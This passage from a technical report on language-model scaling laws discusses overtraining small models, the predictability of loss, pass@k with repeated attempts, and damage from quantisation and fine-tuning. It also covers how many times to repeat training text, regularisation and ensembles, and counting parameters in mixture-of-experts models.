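The small model is closer than the large one to its size limit but further from the irreducible loss, so which model is closer to convergence depends on which limit is meant. Unfinished training accounts for only 15 per cent of the small model's reducible loss, compared with 48 per cent for the large one. The large model still predicts text better, and its final loss is already below the small model's size limit, so if the formula holds, no amount of further training would let the small model catch up. Doubling the small model's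 15 trillion training tokens would lower its loss by only 0.007 nats.

A developer who trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens accepts about 0.05 nats of extra loss in return for a model that costs about a tenth as much to serve as the larger one.

These figures extrapolate a fit that Besiroglu and colleagues made to DeepMind's runs, which used different text and a different tokeniser from Meta's, so they do not predict the loss Meta measured. They also extrapolate to Llama-3.1-8B's ratio of about 1,870 tokens per parameter from runs that Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost entirely below about 100.

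### Whether the loss stays predictable

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues tested whether small runs can predict the loss of heavily overtrained models. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter and no repeated text.

Their formula is the Chinchilla formula rewritten in terms of compute C and the ratio of tokens to parameters, M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, the model size is √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is √(CM/6). If the two exponents are equal and η is half of either, substituting gives

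$$L(C,M)=E+\left(aM^{\eta}+bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

The ratio M appears only inside the bracket. Overtraining should therefore raise the reducible loss at every budget without changing the rate at which it falls as budgets grow. On logarithmic axes, runs with different ratios should form parallel lines, and in the experiments they roughly did.

For the main test, Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to only five runs: four models of up to 411 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest trained again on 320. They then predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7 per cent of the measured loss, although the five runs together took 300 times less compute than the larger run, not counting a search over 435 small models to find good settings. The error was also 0.7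 per cent for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

An error of 0.7 per cent is small for planning a training run but large for judging how complete the run is. The error is a percentage of the whole loss, most of which is entropy. At a loss of 2 nats, it is 0.014 nats, nearly half the data term in the 8-billion-parameter example.

Benchmark scores were predictable only on average. Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve relating loss to the average error on 17 tests, and it predicted the 1.4-billion-parameter model's average error to within 3.6 per cent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, predictions on four individual tests were off by 2 to 82 per cent, depending on the test and the training text. Predictions of loss also failed in some conditions, such as training on only 5 tokens per parameter, and often failed when a model trained on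 English web text was tested on code.

Sardana and colleagues tested higher ratios of tokens to parameters, with less reassuring results. They trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 up to 10,000 for the smallest model. Loss was still falling at the highest ratio tested for every model size. But the Chinchilla formula overestimated the benefit of more text when they fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. By the constants they report, that fit predicts that a 150-million-parameter model's loss will fall by about 0.56 nats between 100 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, while a fit to all the runs predicts about 0.34. No version of the formula fitted the smallest model's long runs well.

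A developer who extrapolates from ordinary runs will probably overestimate the benefit of long training. The fit by Gadre and colleagues included one overtrained run and reached only 640 tokens per parameter, which may be why it was more accurate. If the bias found by Sardana and colleagues carries over to the corrected Chinchilla constants, the gap in loss between the 8-billion and 77-billion models is wider than in the table, because the formula overstates how much the small model gains from its last trillions of tokens.

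*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) supports the parallel lines at ratios up to 2,200 tokens per parameter. Its 672 training runs included 292 with ordinary transformers and 380 with xLSTM, a network design whose compute grows more slowly with the length of the text. For both designs, the rate of improvement with compute stayed constant as the ratio grew. However, no run used more than about 2 trillion tokens, so the highest ratios were tested only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Beck and colleagues also got a better fit by adding a sixth constant to the Chinchilla formula, an exponent on the sum of the size and data terms. This agrees with Sardana and colleagues' finding that the original formula is too rigid to cover such a wide range of ratios.

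### Several attempts at each question

The lifetime-cost problem assumes that the model answers each request once, but developers increasingly let a model try many times. A small model can make more attempts for the same money. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of attempts to the optimisation and calls the result Train-to-Test scaling laws.

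They measure success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has an 88 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 20 attempts. With the same compute, a model ten times as large could make only two attempts, and it would need to be right 65 per cent of the time to do as well. This measure, called pass@k, suits tasks where the correct answer can be identified, for example by running tests on code. It overstates how useful the small model is when nobody can tell which of the 20 answers is right.

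Roberts and colleagues fix one compute budget for training, 6ND, and another for use, 2Nk, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts at each question. Halving the model's size therefore doubles the number of attempts. They estimate the best combination of N, D and k in two ways. The first adds a term for the number of attempts, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla formula and applies the result to the negative logarithm of pass@k. The second predicts pass@k directly, and must allow for some questions being harder than others. If a model always gets half the questions right and always fails the rest, its average success rate stays at 50 per cent however many attempts it makes, but putting that average into the pass@k formula would wrongly predict near-certain success after many attempts. Roberts and colleagues therefore model the success rates across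 questions as a Beta distribution whose shape depends on the loss.

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They tested the models on four public benchmarks and four sets of a thousand simple questions, written by other language models, on knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. Under both versions, the optimal model was much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and this shift was larger under the second version.

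To check this, Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to 85 of the models, taken from the experiments of Porian and colleagues, and then predicted the results of the other 21, which they had overtrained for the purpose. The average prediction was off by 2.8 per cent for the first version and 8.4 per cent for the second, and both tended to predict better results than the models achieved. Among models trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best overtrained model beat the standard choice on all eight tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9 per cent with about 27 attempts at each question, while one with 455 million reached 27.3 per cent with about two.

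The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of overtraining. On five of the eight tests, the standard choice was a model with 901 million parameters. At that budget, such a model gets a single attempt and only about 5 training tokens per parameter, well below the ratio of 20 to 1. Scores on some benchmarks were also tiny, such as 0.14 per cent against 0.07 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Every model was far smaller than those people use, so Roberts and colleagues' forecasts for budgets up to 10²⁵ operations are a very long extrapolation.

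### Damage from rounding the weights

Developers often make a finished model even cheaper to run by quantising it, or storing its parameters with fewer bits. Parameters usually have 16 bits during training, and rounding them to 8 or 4 saves memory and time. Sardana and colleagues' dollar figures already assume rounding to 8 bits with no loss of quality. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found that rounding reduces a model's quality more the longer it has trained.

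They trained models of 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the parameters afterwards, and measured how much the loss rose. The increase fitted the formula

$$\delta = C_T\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma_{\text{post}}}$$

where P is the number of bits that remain and the other constants come from the fit. The two exponents were similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Every bit removed multiplies it by the same factor. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its parameters as it trains on more text, so an equal disturbance destroys more.

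Extra text then has two opposite effects. One per cent more of it reduces the data term by β per cent of itself and increases the rounding damage by γ_D per cent of itself. Beyond the point where

$$\beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}=\gamma_D\,\delta$$

more training makes the rounded model worse, even though the unrounded one keeps improving. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest models at low precision.

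*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that rounding damage in the Pythia models grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.53, so ten times the text multiplies the damage by 3.4. Combined with the corrected value of β, this exponent puts the turning point where the loss added by rounding is about 70 per cent of the data term, or about 0.02 nats for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The constants come from different models, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, heavily overtrained models are vulnerable because they have so little of the data term left to remove that quite mild rounding can outweigh it.

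Developers can avoid some of the damage by keeping more bits, or by rounding during training so that the parameters adapt. Kumar and colleagues describe the effect of rounding during training as a reduction in the model's effective number of parameters, and *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) does the same. Kumar and colleagues checked their formulas on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact turning point for larger models is unknown.

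### Damage from fine-tuning

Post-training also changes the parameters, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem there in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They separately fine-tuned checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in one training run. For OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterward. When both were fine-tuned to follow instructions using a collection of Anthropic's dialogues, the longer-trained checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test and about 2 per cent lower on science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of a checkpoint with half the pretraining.

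Springer and colleagues did not find this effect in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model at up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because the larger model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, against roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, but their results do not show whether the effect would appear with more training. The OLMo-1B comparison is also confounded because the learning rate was still falling during the run, so the two checkpoints differed in final learning rate as well as amount of training text.

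They therefore trained new models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They first added random noise to the trained models' parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models with more pretraining, and beyond some point this outweighed the benefit of the extra training, so the noisy model got worse. With more noise, that point came earlier in training.

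Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Developers usually choose the learning rate that works best for the new task, but doing so helped only partly. In tests of a 30-million-parameter model on six fine-tuning tasks, long pretraining eventually worsened performance on the new task in two cases and prediction of ordinary web text in four. A lower learning rate helps preserve what the model already does well, but it can leave the model worse at the new task.

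Springer and colleagues also give a mathematical account, for a simplified two-layer linear network that learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the squared error by σ². But once the network has learned it, noise can damage it. With noise of variance γ² in networks of width d, the net change in expected error from learning one more pattern is at least

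$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

The expression is negative for strong patterns and becomes positive when σ falls below 2dγ². Past that point, each further pattern hurts more through noise than it helps. A real language model is not linear, but this explains how training that always improves the original model can make a disturbed copy worse.

The Train-to-Test study seems to show the opposite. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on three of the benchmarks, once on questions and answers together and once on answers only, and the overtrained models still performed better. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct attempt for the best overtrained model and the standard choice at the same budgets.

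| Test and model | Before fine-tuning | Questions and answers | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, overtrained | 1.20 | 56.1 | 66.8 |
| SciQ, standard | 0.22 | 29.0 | 57.6 |
| OpenBookQA, overtrained | 1.40 | 2.80 | 2.60 |
| OpenBookQA, standard | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| ARC-Easy, overtrained | 0.14 | 5.60 | 8.20 |
| ARC-Easy, standard | 0.07 | 1.50 | 3.40 |

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Springer and colleagues hold model size constant and test whether more pretraining helps the fine-tuned model, while Roberts and colleagues hold the budgets constant and compare a small model that has many attempts with a large one that has few. A small model can lose some performance in fine-tuning and still beat the large one because it gets more attempts. After fine-tuning, the optimum moved back towards less text but stayed well above 20 tokens per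 parameter, and Roberts and colleagues take this shift as agreeing with Springer's finding.

Their check is also easier to pass, because they tested each model only on the task it had just been trained for, while much of the damage in the Springer experiments was to other abilities. They used one fixed learning rate and did not measure forgetting. The evidence favours heavy overtraining, even after fine-tuning, for a model that will do one narrow job with many attempts. It is weaker for a general assistant, and neither study covers reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily to build assistants.

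Overtraining also needs a lot of text. Sardana and colleagues assume that the developer always has enough to avoid repeating any during training. At high demand, their cheapest match for a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters has 21.5 billion parameters and needs 27 trillion training tokens, more than six times what the 70-billion-parameter model would use. A developer without that much fresh text has to use a model with more than 21.5 billion parameters or train on the same text again.

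## Deciding how many times to repeat the same text

Training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a fresh one, so the choice between them depends on how much each lowers the loss on new text. On a first reading, each training step works directly towards lowering that loss, as Bengio's argument about gradients shows. On a second reading, the model has already adjusted to the passages, and part of each step goes into fitting their accidental details, such as a misprint or the order of names in a list. A repeated token is therefore normally no more useful than a fresh one from the same source, and a single pass is the sensible default while text is plentiful.

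*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained for one pass over their data consistently had the lowest loss for their compute. But *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on synthetic mathematics in which repetition helped models generalise. The 2023 finding also compares tokens from a single source. When sources differ in quality, repeating good text may help more than adding poor text.

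### How much text there is

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality English text by 2024 if they followed the Chinchilla ratio and kept building larger models. But training sets kept growing. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens, and Essential-Web, a 2025 collection of web text, holds 24 trillion. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues revised their estimate, putting the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected training sets to match that stock in size between 2026 and 2032.

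One compute-optimal pass over 300 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, would require a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 700 times the compute used for Llama 3 405B. Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of fourfold a year for pretraining compute and 3 per cent a year for web text. At those rates, training compute would reach that level in about five years. Developers who overtrain smaller models would use up the text sooner.

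Some kinds of text are already scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that filtering a large multilingual web collection would realistically leave about 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian.

### Effective data and its ceiling

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 passes. The text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each run repeated its whole training text, shuffling it after every pass. Each smaller training text was a subset of the larger ones.

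They then replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with "effective data", the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. For U unique tokens read once and then repeated R times (so R is the number of passes minus one), effective data is

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. The fit gave an R* of about 15, so each extra pass is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

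For four passes, R is 3 and 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) is 2.72. Adding the first pass gives 3.72U of effective data, or 93 per cent of what four times as much fresh text would provide. For forty passes, R is 39 and the effective data is 14.89U, only 37 per cent of what forty times as much fresh text would provide.

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of U | Share of the fresh equivalent | Value of the last pass, against a fresh one |
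|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 3.72 | 93% | 85% |
| 16 | 10.48 | 66% | 38% |
| 40 | 14.89 | 37% | 8% |
| No limit | 16.00 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the exponential vanishes as R grows, leaving U(1 + R*). Repeating a trillion tokens could therefore never do better than one pass over 16 trillion fresh ones, however long training runs. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent for data, endless repetition would reduce the data term to 36 per cent of its one-pass value, and forty passes already reduce it to 37 per cent.

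A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. This result is the main evidence for the common advice that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text.

The forty-pass figure is much less reliable, because in the formula effective data can only grow with repetition, so the predicted loss can only fall. In the runs with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training and finished well above the prediction. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula cannot represent this rise, and expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training text too closely) would prevent it. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues also removed most of the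 overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

### What regularisation recovered

Kim and colleagues tested this directly by training models on 200 million tokens. Under the standard recipe, their 300-million-parameter model overfit after too many passes, contrary to the formula's prediction, and larger models hardly helped. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each size, ten times the parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

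Weight decay solved this problem by penalizing large parameter values, shrinking every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and 3.2 for their two largest. The best results used 16 passes through the text for models with up to 300 million parameters and 8 for larger ones.

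Each ensemble averaged the predictions of models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single regularised model of any size. This may be because one model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns, and separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this, the best members for a large ensemble were trained with twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as the best single model. Each member overfits somewhat, but averaging their predictions cancels part of the resulting error.

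Kim and colleagues measured data efficiency by calculating how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much text to match strong weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match strong weight decay combined with ensembles. Both figures are based on estimated limits for infinitely large models and ensembles. For models they actually trained, the factors were 2.09 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

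Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained single model of the same size.

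The reported gain is even larger for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on all 73 billion averaged 39.2. But the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the settings of an earlier study. Reducing the batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, so some of the ensemble's lead is probably due to better tuning.

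### Adding a penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built the rise in loss into the formula. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their simplest version is

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}}+P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

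Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and the last term charges for overfitting. The charge grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a large model pays more for rereading a small text. The best number of passes is the one at which a further repeat reduces the data term by exactly as much as it adds to the penalty:

$$\beta\,\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}}=P\,(1+R)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

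With the constants for ordinary weight decay and 200 million unique tokens, a 250-million-parameter model does best with about eight passes, and a 1-billion-parameter model with about three. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70 per cent and roughly doubles the best number of passes. But when no text was repeated, strong weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget.

Lovelace and colleagues checked the formula by training what each competing formula gave as the best configuration. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the results were:

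| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The configuration from the new formula reaches a loss about 0.09 nats lower than the one from Muennighoff's formula. This is stronger evidence for the new formula than a good fit to existing runs, because the 2.2-billion-parameter model was larger than any model used in the fit.

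The two groups give opposite advice about extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend using most of it for more passes and less of it for more parameters. Their formula discounts repeats, and it also discounts each parameter added beyond the size that is compute-optimal for the unique text. Lovelace and colleagues traced the advice to the formula's underlying constants, which Muennighoff's group had taken from DeepMind's runs on C4. Those constants explain only 71 per cent of the variation in the Muennighoff group's own one-pass results. After the constants were refitted, they explained 99 per cent, the discount on parameters almost disappeared, and the advice changed to larger models with fewer passes.

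The reanalysis is convincing about the formula, but it does not overturn a direct test by Muennighoff and colleagues. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, they trained a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla division would give it, and it reached a lower loss than the Chinchilla-sized model. Lovelace and colleagues ran their own direct comparisons on at most 500 million unique tokens, so it remains unsettled which advice is right for tens of billions of tokens.

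Muennighoff and Lovelace and their colleagues agree more than it seems about the shape of the curve. Muennighoff's effective-data formula explained 58 per cent of the variation among Lovelace's runs on repeated text with ordinary weight decay, and 95 per cent with strong weight decay. Muennighoff and colleagues were largely right that regularisation would make their formula work.

### The four-pass rule at other scales

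In Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the value of a repeat also depends on the model, but through R*. They keep the effective-data formula and let its constant vary:

$$R^{*}=K\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{\rho}N^{\sigma}$$

Both exponents were about −0.4, so repeats lose value faster for larger models and for models with more unique tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted constants give an R* of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters, 4 for 600 million and 2 for 3 billion, compared with Muennighoff's fixed value of 15. Qin and colleagues define the best number of passes as the number that achieves 90 per cent of the maximum benefit of repetition. They conclude that the four-pass rule holds only for models with around 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio. The best number is higher for smaller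 models and lower for larger or more heavily trained ones.

The largest model in the fit had 600 million parameters, so even the 3-billion figure is an extrapolation. Qin and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting the formula to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the rest. The typical error was about 8 per cent of the loss, which they describe as a clean transfer. But that error is sixteen times the 0.5 per cent increase in loss that Muennighoff and colleagues measured when they used four passes over the same text instead of fresh text.

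That measurement can also be used to check Qin's formula. For a model of 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion unique tokens, Qin's constants give an R* of about 2.4, so four passes over the text count as 2.7 passes' worth of fresh text. The predicted loss is about 2 per cent higher than with fresh text, which is four times the measured difference. This suggests that the formula overestimates the harm from repetition in large models, but a single mismatch does not refute it, because the two groups used different text and tokenisers and Qin's exponents have wide error margins.

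### A scarce source inside plentiful text

Developers seldom have to repeat everything. More often one valuable source is small, such as text in a minority language, and general web text is abundant. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case with over 2,000 runs on models of 101 to 805 million parameters. If a fraction h of all D training tokens comes from a scarce source with U unique tokens, the model reads that source

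$$r=\frac{hD}{U}$$

times. In the main experiments the scarce source was German, limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the rest of the text was English.

Loss on new German text was lowest with as many as 15 to 20 readings of the German training text, far more than the usual four. With 50 million German tokens, the best mixture was 9.5 per cent German for a 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 per cent for a 539-million-parameter model, which trained on about five times as much text in total. Both mixtures amount to about 20 readings. Sedova and colleagues attribute this tolerance for repetition to the English text, which acts as a regulariser by continuing to supply fresh tokens. Larger models began to overfit the German text sooner, but reached a lower loss before they did.

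A stricter quality filter also leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it more often, while a looser filter leaves more text of slightly lower quality. In one comparison, the looser filter worked better. After 30 billion training tokens, training on about the top 10 per cent of a web collection gave a loss of 2.33, while training on the top 1 per cent gave 2.80, measured on the examples used to build the quality classifier.

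Li and colleagues also repeated one source inside fresh web text, but they increased the total training text in proportion to model size, to over 100 tokens per parameter. They tried one to seven readings and found that about five worked best for mathematics and fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. The best number depended mostly on how predictable the source was, with a correlation of −0.94 between the best number and the lowest loss reached. In their theoretical model, each repeat reduces the error from unlearned patterns but increases the error from fitted noise, so the best number of readings is lower for noisier text.

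The gap between five readings and twenty may come partly from the scarce source's share of the training tokens. In Li's experiments the unique text made up 2.5 to 10 per cent of all training tokens, so five readings filled up to half of the run. Sedova's 50 million German tokens made up at most about 0.5 per cent, so twenty readings still left more than 90 per cent of the run for English. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of readings depended on the size of the scarce source. Li and colleagues found that it hardly did, but they tested a much narrower range.

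The studies also disagree about how model size affects the value of repetition. Li and colleagues found that the best number of readings rises slightly with model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. They attribute earlier contrary results to enlarging the model without adding text, which leaves fewer tokens per parameter. When they did the same, the best number fell in their experiments too. This doesn't explain the result from Qin and colleagues, who estimated the effect of size separately from the ratio and still found that repeats lose value as models grow.

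Li and colleagues recommend using a small model, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, to find the best number of times to read the text, then treating that number as a safe choice for the large model. If repeats lose value as models grow, as in Qin's fit, that number would be too high. Only one group's experiments included fresh text alongside the repeated text, which could explain the conflict, but neither group tested both versions.

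### Masked, diffused and rephrased text

A developer can also alter the text between repetitions. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models to predict the next token both from the original passage and from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. Different tokens are hidden each time, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised details. When added to strong weight decay, this method lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million unique tokens from 3.347 to 3.317. At 200 to 400 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, but it requires two forward passes for each batch.

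Diffusion language models take hiding further by learning to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, instead of predicting the text from left to right. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the effective-data formula and found that diffusion models gain more from repeated text. Xu and colleagues reproduced diffusion's advantage with models of 257 million parameters and ordinary weight decay, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the left-to-right model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the left-to-right model 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so this small gap is weak evidence that the left-to-right model is better. Most of diffusion's reported advantage seems to have come from comparing it with poorly regularised models.

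Qin and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rephrase each document up to 16 times, for example as a list of questions and answers or as a table. At 20 tokens per parameter, rephrasing could contribute more than plain repetition for models under about 50 million parameters, and less for those above about 190 million. By extrapolation, they expect rephrasing to be ineffective for models with at least 7 billion parameters trained on at least four times the Chinchilla amount of text. They did not count the compute needed for rewriting. The rewriting model was also trained on other text, so rephrased documents may contain information that the original collection did not. A stronger rewriter might give better results.

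### The limit of a fixed text

All these methods try to get closer to the best loss that a fixed text allows, which is different from the loss of a perfect predictor of the source. Suppose the training text reports ten tosses of a fair coin, seven of them heads. A model that matches this record gives heads a probability of 0.7, and its average loss on new tosses is 0.780 nats, compared with 0.693 for a perfect predictor. Reading the same ten reports again cannot correct the error, because nothing in them shows that the coin is fair. A model large enough to memorise each report can do even worse. Its training loss would approach zero, far below the coin's entropy, while its predictions for new tosses would be confident and often wrong.

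Language has many such cases, among them rare words, obscure facts and events that the text mentions once or never. More passes and better regularisation help a model to use the evidence in the text, but a fixed text contains only so much evidence about the source. In Qin's formula the limit for a model of N parameters is

$$E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{\left(U(1+R^{*})\right)^{\beta}}$$

The last term stays positive for any finite U, even if the model is infinitely large.

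How far this limit lies above the irreducible loss is hard to measure. By the estimates of Kim and colleagues, the difference is about 1.2 nats for 200 million tokens. Xu and colleagues fitted a formula in which shortages of parameters and of text interact instead of simply adding up:

$$L=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}}+\frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

This formula predicted losses for 400 million tokens from runs on smaller texts with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula, and it also fitted Kim's results better. But it puts the lowest loss reachable with unlimited text at only 0.306 nats, while Kim's estimates put it at about 1.9. Differences in tokenisers are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Formulas that give similar predictions for hundreds of millions of tokens can give very different ones for unlimited text, so these experiments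 show that more text would help but not how low the loss could go.

Repetition can reduce loss much less for models trained on trillions of tokens. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the data term was only 0.032 nats. Endless repetition would remove about 0.02 nats of that if R* is 15, but only 0.002 if R* is about 0.2, as Qin's formula gives at this size and ratio. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and both are small compared with the size term of 0.173 nats, which repetition does not reduce.

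## Reading published training reports for size, tokens and passes

Most experiments on repetition used millions or billions of tokens, while developers now train on tens of trillions. Checking whether developers really train on their text about once, and stop while the loss is still falling, requires evidence from runs of that size. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually publish the number of parameters and tokens. It is harder to find out how many times they trained on each source, or whether the loss was still falling when they stopped.

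### Total and active parameters

Most large open-weight models released since 2024 are mixtures of experts, which makes it unclear which parameters to count when measuring their size. A dense model, such as Chinchilla or Llama 3, uses every parameter to process every token. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 384 experts per layer from which the router picks 6, plus one that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token.

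Training compute depends on the active parameters, because the model does no arithmetic with experts that the router passes over:

$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the active parameter count and the number of tokens gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. Using the total parameter count instead would overstate V4-Pro's compute by a factor of 33.

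The total parameter count still matters, because the inactive experts hold what the model has learned from other tokens. But each expert processes only part of the text. If V4-Pro's router spreads the tokens evenly, which DeepSeek's training method encourages, each expert processes 6/384 of them, or roughly 500 billion.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens. The dense model has 8.59 billion parameters, which gives about 1,220 tokens per parameter. The other is a mixture of experts with 32.14 billion parameters, of which 3.83 billion are active, which gives 327 tokens per total parameter and 2,740 per active one. The mixture of experts is therefore more than twice as overtrained as the dense model if only active parameters are counted, but much less overtrained if all of them are.

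Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to dense models, so neither the total nor the active parameter count of a mixture of experts can simply replace N. One comparison suggests that the total can be the better guide to quality. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models, including a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion. Both were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had about a seventh as many active parameters as the dense model, but its loss stayed close to the dense model's throughout training, and it finished within 1.2 to 3.7 points of the dense model on four benchmarks. The mixture of experts also had a new attention design, so this pair can't show how well the total predicts quality in general.

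Even the active parameter count depends on whether the vocabulary layers are included. The K2 Team's figure of 4.7 billion for that model excludes them, much as Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings. Including them raises the count to 5.9 billion and lowers the tokens per active parameter by about a fifth.

### The published figures

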